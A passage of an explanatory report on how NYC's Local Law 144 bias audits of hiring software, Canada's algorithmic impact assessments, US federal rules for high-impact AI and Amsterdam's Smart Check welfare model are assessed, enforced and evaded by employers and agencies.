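OpenAI chose its own tests for GPT-4o and judged the results itself. New York City gives employers less freedom over hiring software, at least on paper. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use certain automated tools to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. Over the next 16 months, researchers who searched for published audit reports found only 44.

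### What employers have to do

The city's consumer protection agency set out the details in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It applies to early screening as well as to the final choice. However, the software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which under the rules happens in only three situations:

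- the employer relies on the software's output alone;
- the output counts for more than any other single criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The department's presentation for auditors, *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, gives an example of the third situation. Recruiters choose ten applicants to interview, and the software then removes the ones it rates as a poor fit. The law does not cover software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite, because those people have not applied yet.

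An employer with a covered tool must have it audited every year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

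Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on the audit's results. The department confirms this in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), and adds that other laws against discrimination still apply. In one of the rules' worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives above-average scores to 75 percent of Hispanic men and 25 percent of Asian women. An employer could post those results and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The audit is therefore a weak launch gate, because employers must have one before using a tool, but the law allows them to use the tool whatever the result.

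### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. A ratio of 1 means both groups advance at the same rate. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. A higher ratio doesn't prove that a tool is lawful. At the retail chain in the earlier example, the original tool's ratio for women was 0.58 (14 ÷ 24), and the repaired tool's was 0.88 (18.5 ÷ 21).

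The calculation is different for tools that give scores, as the chain's does. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose the chain's original tool places half of the men and half of the women above the median, but still favours men near the top:

| Cut-off | Men (1,200) | Women (800) | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
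| Above the median, as the audit counts | 600 (50%) | 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Top fifth, which recruiters read | 288 (24%) | 112 (14%) | 0.58 |

The chain could publish a perfect ratio for a tool that seriously disadvantages women, even if the auditor followed every rule.

The ratio leaves out several other things:

- It covers only sex, race and ethnicity. An audit need not examine disability, age or pregnancy.
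- It doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would get excellent ratios.
- It omits applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor only has to report how many there are.
- An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, this removed 20 percent of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.
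- It gives no comparison with human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether a person would treat them better or worse.

Applicants whose sex or race is unknown can make a large difference to an audit's result. In the first worked example in the city's rules, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52 percent), so the ratio of the two rates is 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the ratio would fall to 0.51, and if it had selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Neither extreme is likely, but a reader who sees only the 0.84 would not know how wide the range is.

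A single selection can also change a small group's ratio substantially. In the same example, the tool selects seven of the 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The 2 percent rule exists to avoid drawing conclusions from numbers this small, which is reasonable, but it means the audits provide the least information about some of the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

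### The choices left to employers and auditors

The employer decides whether its tool is covered. Suppose two companies buy the same software. The first gives the software's score a weight of 34 percent, and an interview and a written test 33 percent each. The second gives the interview 34 percent and the other two 33 percent each. Only the first company needs an audit, although the software has almost the same influence on who gets hired at both. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

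This narrow scope resulted partly from lobbying. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules and found that software vendors had pushed for narrower definitions and more exceptions. Civil society groups wanted the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

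An employer with a covered tool chooses its own auditor. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, and vendors may commission audits of their own products.

For their main study, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They had sent 42 invitations, and some firms that had published audits declined, so the sample may lean towards people willing to discuss the law's problems. Interviewees disagreed about what an auditor's role was. Some only did the calculation, while others also helped clients to prepare or advised them on reducing bias, which two interviewees pointed out would breach the rules for financial auditors.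 In some early audits, another department of the employer did the work, on the theory that this was independent enough, although the rules exclude the employer's own staff.

Getting the data was often the hardest part. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor usually has the data, and several auditors had to negotiate around trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements. Interviewees also said that auditors often inferred applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids this. One client had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the national figure.

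Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose which data to use. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules allow an employer to limit the data to certain years or regions if the published summary explains why. The rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024).

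### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, for an audit report and a notice to candidates. After checking the results and emailing the employers for corrections, the researchers found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had reports and 12 had notices.

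Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so it includes few restaurants or small shops and doesn't represent all of the city's employers. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study, which probably made published audits look more common than they are. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

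It is tempting to conclude that about 95 percent of these employers were breaking the law. But the share with a visible audit depends on two unknown numbers:

share with a published audit = share with a covered tool × share of those that publish

| Share with a covered tool | Share of those that publish | Share with a published audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |

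The students would have found about the same number of audits whether every employer obeyed the law (first row) or nine out of ten employers with a covered tool broke it (last row). Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation or legitimate. An employer without a visible audit might not use such software, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it is hiding or that the students failed to find.

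Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, but their replies don't settle whether it did, because the law lets each employer decide that for itself.

There is better evidence that some employers hide bad results. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. One employer posted an audit with low ratios for two groups and later removed it. It did not explain why, and may just have stopped using the tool in New York.

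Lawyers may have good reason to advise companies against publishing their audits. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, whereas the city rarely fines anyone. Suppose a company that doesn't publish has a 1 percent chance each year of paying the maximum fine, an expected cost of about $5,500. If publishing raised its chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit by one percentage point, that would add an expected cost of $10,000. These odds are invented, but they show how a disclosure law with weak enforcement can make hiding a problem cheaper than reporting it.

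### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations and 11 auditors, containing 116 audits in total, since one report may cover several tools or types of job. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to manage applications. That software often automates some of the processing, but much of it may fall outside the law.

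In this larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, while Wright and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of ratios were that low. The figures differ partly because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If 2.3 percent of ratios were low and were spread randomly across audits, about 42 percent of full audits would contain at least one. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence that a tool discriminates, especially when the group is small.

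Missing data is a more serious problem. Sex or race was missing for some applicants in 83 percent of audits, and in several of them the people with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8, the usual warning level, if all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined. Under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28 percent of the ratios could fall below that level.

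About 16 percent of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records. The city permits this when there are too few real records, and it sets no standard for the test data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will show roughly equal treatment of every group, regardless of how the tool would score real applicants.

Even real data may come from other employers. Employers that use the same tool can share an audit based on their pooled records, as long as each one that has already used the tool contributes some. JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, all by DCI Consulting Group, that probably included some of the same underlying results. Pooling can be a sensible way to get enough data, but a reader cannot tell whether the ratio describes JetBlue's hiring or mainly that of other employers.

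Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Many employers also stopped doing the yearly audits or did not publish them. The researchers could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

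The law has had some effect inside companies. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. It stopped because of the legal duty, not an audit result, and applicants benefit only if human recruiters treat them more fairly. One auditor in the study by Groves and colleagues said that clients had, for the first time, written a single document explaining how an AI system worked. Wright and colleagues think the law's most promising effect is that it gets companies to pause to measure and discuss their tools. None of the studies could show whether discrimination in hiring has fallen.

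### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This was a poor method because applicants seldom know that software has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025.

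The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, and tried to complain about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of these test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, the audit firm mentioned above, and DLA Piper advises employers on the law. Both firms have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, but their main figures agree.

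The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Department staff did not use their formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although both were available to them.

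Nobody has tested these 17 potential violations in a hearing, and one company may account for several. Still, both groups examined the same companies, so the difference comes from how carefully they looked. The comparison probably understates the problem, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. An employer that had ignored the law completely could not have been on those lists.

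The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, more help from the technology office, more use of interviews and software demonstrations, and checks on whether employers renew their audits every year. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to investigate all 17 possible violations, though it might look at some.

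So the promised improvements mostly help with cases already brought to the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law lets the department look for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues had written that it gives the department no such power. If the auditors are right, the city would not need a new law to start checking employers that have published nothing.

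### Who picks and pays the auditor

Even an honest auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company being audited can hire someone else next year. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the auditor's fee could make independence difficult, a concern that also applies to outside assessors of frontier AI developers. None of the New York studies can measure this effect, because employers choose their auditors. If lenient auditors report better ratios, they may be hiding problems, or they may attract clients with better tools.

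A randomised experiment on pollution offers stronger evidence. The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to have their emissions audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan compared plants that kept this arrangement with a randomly chosen group whose auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Plants in the second group could not pick a friendly auditor or threaten to withhold payment. Other inspectors remeasured some of the emissions, so the auditors knew that a false reading might be discovered.

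Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their emissions. Because chance determined which plants followed the new rules, the difference is unlikely to come from cleaner plants choosing stricter auditors. However, the researchers changed several things at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the payment and the repeat measurements.

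The basic lesson probably applies to software. New York could charge every employer with a covered tool the same fee, assign auditors from a qualified pool and have a second auditor repeat some of the calculations. But three differences would limit the benefit:

- **Gujarat had a legal limit on emissions.** An honest report could get a plant into trouble with the regulator, so the plant had a reason to pollute less. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an honest report of 0.6 might lead to a lawsuit but would not break that law.
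- **An inspector can measure a chimney again.** An auditor of hiring software mostly works with records that the employer or vendor hands over. If the vendor leaves out the worst year, a randomly assigned auditor will calculate the wrong ratio just as faithfully as one the employer chose.
- **The experiment covered plants that were already subject to audits.** A New York employer can avoid the audit altogether by deciding that its tool doesn't count. Stricter auditors might even encourage more employers to do so.

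Random assignment could also make audits less thorough, because an auditor who sees a company once and doesn't know its software may miss things that a familiar one would notice. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that working closely with clients had improved the clients' records and made a better audit possible.

Repeat checks would be the easiest part to adopt, because they don't require the city to take over the market for audits. If the city required employers to keep the underlying records, its technology office could obtain them for a random fifth of published audits, about nine of the 44 reports, and recalculate the ratios. The office could also ask the vendor for the complete data, which would make it harder to leave out a year with bad results. These checks would still miss employers that publish nothing, unless the city also required every company that uses software to rank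 applicants to register that software, whatever weight the company says it gives the score.

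## Assessments that Canadian and US agencies must complete before using AI

Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to assess new automated decision systems before using them, with a named official responsible for each assessment. A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI and to stop using any that doesn't meet minimum conditions. Both go further than New York City's Local Law 144, which lets an employer publish a bad result and keep using the tool. Under the federal rules, an assessment can lead to extra duties or, in the United States, a halt. There is much better evidence of what officials must sign than of whether they changed or refused any launches.

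### Who is responsible in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they get a visa or a benefit. A model that counts whales in aerial photographs needs no assessment, and neither does a system still in a test environment.

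The assistant deputy minister who runs the programme is responsible for the assessment, unless the deputy head (the civil servant in charge of the department) names someone else. The responsible official must complete the assessment, publish it before launch, put the required safeguards in place and keep the assessment up to date.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* says departments should complete the assessment twice, first at the start of the design phase, when changes are easy to make, and again before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system they built. They publish the second version on the government's open data website. They must also consult their lawyers before they develop or buy a system. In principle, these early steps solve the problem of reviews that begin only days before a launch.

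### How answers become a score

The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning consultation and safeguards. The risk answers can add up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 of these, questions about the system's impact for up to 52, and everything else for up to 62. The mitigation answers can add up to 77 points, and they affect the result only if the department gets at least 80 percent of them:

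current score = raw risk score, if mitigation is below 80% of 77

current score = 0.85 × raw risk score, if mitigation is 80% of 77 or more

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. This table lists the directive's duties before the June 2025 amendments, but expert review and human involvement still increase with the level.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision about a client | Extra approval to operate |
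|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person decides | Deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person decides | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a department builds a tool to decide who gets a housing grant, and its risk answers total 96 of 169 points, or 57 percent, which puts it at Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, or 79 percent, the tool stays at that level. With 62 points, it passes the 80 percent mark, so its risk score falls to 81.6 (0.85 × 96), or 48 percent, and the tool drops to Level II. Under the duties in the table, the deputy head would no longer have to approve the tool, and it could refuse applicants without a person making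 the final decision.

Giving credit for safeguards is reasonable, but a single point should not matter this much. The department also awards itself the points, although it must be ready to show evidence if asked.

Two other features of the scoring can make a system look safer than it is. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so an unknown risk scores the same as no risk. The total is also a simple sum, so a system with the worst possible answers on both the type of decision and its impact would have 60 points, or 36 percent, and would need 27 more from other areas to reach Level III. Most systems that seriously harm people probably also use personal data, which would add some of those points, but the result would still depend partly on how the department stores its data.

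### One published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts claims for employment insurance, the national unemployment benefit. The assessment used an earlier version of the questionnaire. New information about a claim may require an officer to recalculate the payment, and about 300,000 of these tasks arise each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change, and officers can work on the others.

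The model scored 30 points and came out at Level I:

| Answers | Points |
|---|---|
| It uses personal information | 4 |
| It combines data from several sources | 4 |
| It connects to other IT systems | 4 |
| Other answers about data | 6 |
| Effects on rights, equality and privacy, health, economic interests and the environment (five questions) | 5 |
| Everything else | 7 |

The department chose "little to no impact" for all five questions about effects, and each answer added one point to the score. Connecting to other IT systems added nearly as many points as those five answers combined.

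The answer about economic interests is hard to accept without more evidence. The department wrote that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90 percent, and that the worst case is that the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more money. The 90 percent could mean several things. If it means that nine out of ten closed cases needed no change, then 10,000 of every 100,000 closed cases would have needed one, some of them in the claimant's favour. Staff check a random sample of closed cases by hand and recalculate any claim that a claimant asks about. But at Level I the department had no duty to tell claimants about the system, and people who don't know that their benefit is too low are unlikely to ask.

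Other answers suggest that nobody read the form closely. The department gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in answer to six questions, including why the effects on people's rights and on equality would be small. It says in one place that the system connects to other IT systems, but elsewhere takes a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no such connections. It consulted nobody outside the federal government and had not analysed how the data might affect different groups of people. It also answered that the clients, people claiming unemployment benefit, were not particularly vulnerable.

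None of this proves that the model is harmful, and a backlog also hurts claimants, who have to wait for money they are owed. But the department faced no penalty for the contradictions, and Level I did not require an expert review, which might have found them. Outsiders can see them only because the directive requires departments to publish the form, a requirement that Meta and OpenAI do not face.

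Similar projects can also end up with different duties. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for what looks like a related model for reducing the same backlog lists a lower raw score, 27, but puts the system at Level II. The department may have used a version of the questionnaire with a different maximum score.

### How many systems have an assessment

In April 2024 the Canadian government's public collection held 18 assessments. Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had spent two years finding government AI projects through news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. Her database listed 303 automated tools, 95 percent of them in federal agencies, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. A government spokesperson said that many AI applications have no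 direct impact on individuals or businesses and so fall outside the directive.

This is a fair explanation for part of the gap. The database also included pilots that had ended, and at the time the directive covered only systems that departments had developed or bought since April 2020. Still, 18 assessments would be enough only if no more than about 6 percent of the roughly 288 federal tools needed one. The list included software for sorting visa applications, flagging unusual bankruptcy filings and shortlisting job candidates, so the share that needed one could easily be higher.

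The government published its AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. About 160 were in production. About 88 used personal information, and about 100 other entries did not specify the data used. Only 42 of the more than 200 departments and agencies appeared in the register, though some of the others may not use AI.

Das and colleagues found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use. Such systems can still need assessment, as the employment insurance model does, which is also a tool for staff and is on the register. The researchers warn that registers like this can turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". They studied only what departments chose to write about the systems, so their results don't show how well the software works.

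The register would be more useful if each entry linked to the system's assessment or explained why it didn't need one. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, recommended such links while the government was still designing the register, and noted that only some of the assessments that should be public could be found on the government's website. Departments continue to publish assessments, including one from November 2025 on the *Open Government Portal* for a model that helps process study permit extensions. The government describes the register as an early version and planned public consultations on it for 2026.

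### What Canada's reviews changed

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reviews the directive every two years. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed expert review and the timing of publication among the problems. After amendments in April 2023, departments had to publish the assessment and the expert review, or a summary of the review, before launch.

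The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) turned to whether departments were following the rules. It proposed that the responsible official approve each assessment before publication. Before launch, the official would also have to approve a summary of how the system was fair, effective and compliant, and the Secretariat would publish a yearly overview. So for the directive's first five years, the named official had to make sure an assessment existed, but no rule explicitly required that person to approve its contents. The employment insurance form names a senior economic analyst as its respondent.

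The Government of Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more detailed questions in the assessment. Departments must now approve their assessments each time they update them. Systems already in use had until June 24, 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting US risk guidance to Canada.

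The Secretariat can help a department write a better assessment, but the department doesn't have to accept the help. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, Deshaies, an official whose team gives departments feedback on their drafts, said that assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. They tended to be more robust when departments worked with the team. This may be because the advice is good, or because careful departments are more likely to ask for it.

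### The US rules for high-impact AI

OMB issued its memorandum, M-25-21, on April 3, 2025. It replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration and kept many of its requirements. The duties apply to high-impact AI, which Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes OMB as defining by whether the output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency that uses such a system must, according to a summary in the National Law Review:

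- test it before deployment, for benefits as well as risks;
- complete an impact assessment before deployment and keep it current, covering the system's purpose, performance and continuing effects;
- train staff and make sure that people can intervene;
- offer people a remedy or an appeal against decisions that AI helped to make;
- pause or stop using the system if it doesn't meet these conditions.

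Because of the last duty, AI systems must meet the memorandum's requirements before launch. The duty also applies to systems already in use. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the deadline was April 3, 2026.

An agency can also keep a system running by waiving one or more of the conditions. It must track each waiver, report it to OMB and publish it with a justification. Waivers weaken the requirements, but a published waiver is at least a clear record that someone accepted the residual risk. Canada's directive requires no such record when a department decides that a system is out of scope.

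Each agency also had to appoint a Chief AI Officer within 60 days to set up its process for high-impact AI, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. The largest agencies needed an AI governance board within 90 days. The memorandum lets the Chief AI Officer waive safeguards, but a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The same person may therefore have to promote AI and decide when it can run without a safeguard. Product teams at Meta gained a similar double role in 2025, but a Chief AI Officer's waivers have to be public, so readers can check whether the reasons make sense.

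These accounts explain the duties but don't show how many systems met the April 2026 deadline, received a waiver or were switched off. Agencies must list their AI uses in yearly inventories and publish decisions about risk, which should help to fill that gap. But a high compliance rate could be misleading, since each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact. Suppose an agency labels 10 systems as high-impact, brings 8 into line and waives conditions for the other 2. Its compliance rate is 80 percent. If an independent reviewer would have labeled those 10 systems and 10 others that meet none of the conditions, the rate by the reviewer's count would be 40 percent.

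So auditors would also need to look at systems without the label. They could take a random sample from the inventory, ask what officials do with each system's output, and count how many systems they would have classified differently. They would also need another source, such as purchasing records, to find systems that an agency left out of the inventory.

### New York City relies on agencies to report themselves

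In 2023, the New York State Comptroller audited how New York City manages its own agencies' AI and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". The audit covered agencies including the police, the education department and the child welfare agency. Smart Cities Dive reports that a follow-up dated August 27, 2026 found the city had only partially carried out each of the audit's three recommendations.

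New York City had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and started assessing risks. But the assessments were done on a "consultative or voluntary basis", and the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city still had no requirements for approving a tool and no procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

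Voluntary assessment is particularly weak when agencies also report their own systems. An agency with a troublesome system can skip the assessment and leave the system off the list, and the central office may never find out. A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest yearly report, from March 2026, listed a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more fully, but they may also just be using more software, and we can't tell from the total how many tools are missing.

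A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability could do some of this checking. City laws require it to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and create a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said over the summer the budget included six positions, but it had announced nothing more about the office's work when City & State reported on the audit.

The state government has similar problems. In a separate audit of four state agencies, the Comptroller found central guidance and oversight of AI "inadequate", according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

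### The European Union's version

Article 27 of the EU AI Act imposes a comparable duty. Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk AI, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights. It has to describe how it will use the system, who could be affected and how, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then report the results to a national supervisory authority. The duty was to start on August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments called the digital omnibus postpones it to December 2, 2027.

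Article 27 is broader than Canada's questionnaire in one useful way, because it covers harm to particular groups without reducing the answers to a single score. But it doesn't require a named official to approve the assessment. No finding automatically blocks the system either, so a supervisory authority that receives a worrying report would have to decide what to do.

### Whether naming an official changed decisions

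In Canada, naming a responsible official seems to have changed who signs assessments more than which systems departments launch. That official usually runs the programme the system is for, and at Levels I and II nobody else has to approve it. The employment insurance assessment got through this process with contradictory answers. One assessment can't represent all of them, but it shows that an official can be responsible for an assessment without anyone reading it critically.

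Some apparent successes may have other explanations. Canada's immigration department told CTV News that its automated systems can't refuse an application or recommend a refusal. That safeguard is valuable, but the department may have chosen it for reasons other than the directive, since it began two of its pilots for sorting visa applications in 2018, before the directive existed. The Public Health Agency of Canada dropped a project that searched social media for warning signs of suicide, and gave cost and "methodologies" among its reasons. A clearer case is Amsterdam, which stopped a welfare-fraud model after a pilot.

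The deputy head's approval at Level III is more promising, because a deputy head answers for the whole department and has less reason than a programme manager to care about one launch date. But this approval applies only to systems that reach Level III, and departments fill in the questionnaire that determines the level.

Canada already has most of the records needed to find out whether its assessments work. Departments complete one version at the start of design and another before launch, but they only have to publish the second. If they published both, anyone could see whether a team had added an appeal process, removed a data source or kept a person in charge of refusals. The Secretariat could also count the projects that completed the first version but never the second, then ask the responsible officials why the projects stopped.

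## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, stopped after a pilot

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias, corrected a bias against migrants, and then tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications. The correction did not work in this pilot, and the politician responsible ended the project in November 2023, 20 months after welfare recipients had told the city to stop.

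Outsiders know a lot about this case because the city gave journalists access. The newspaper Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, obtained several versions of the model. Their joint story is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although the differences were small.

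### What the model did

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the screening, send fewer applicants to investigators and find more real errors among them. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

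The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model in which each feature (each fact about the applicant) makes its own visible contribution to the score. In simplified form:

risk score = starting value + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature 15

Staff could therefore see whether an applicant's assets or the number of addresses on file had raised the score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

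The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The model was learning what past investigators had considered worth pursuing, along with any prejudices they had.

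### Experts approved and recipients objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms, described three human checks. One employee would confirm that a flagged application deserved an investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

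In the autumn of 2021, city staff also presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued." According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, members objected to the use of age as a risk factor, the lack of democratic control, and the processing of so much personal data to find a few irregular applications.

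The last of these objections did not depend on how well the model worked. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3 percent, which would be about 48 out of 1,600. The model also looked for serious errors, so the city had more cases to find than those. But even a perfectly fair model would have to process the data of all 1,600 applicants to find them, and no bias test could show whether that intrusion was justified.

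Welfare recipients got the team to remove age and reduce the number of variables, but they had no power to stop the model. The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, when officials had planned to start the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea.

### The first bias tests

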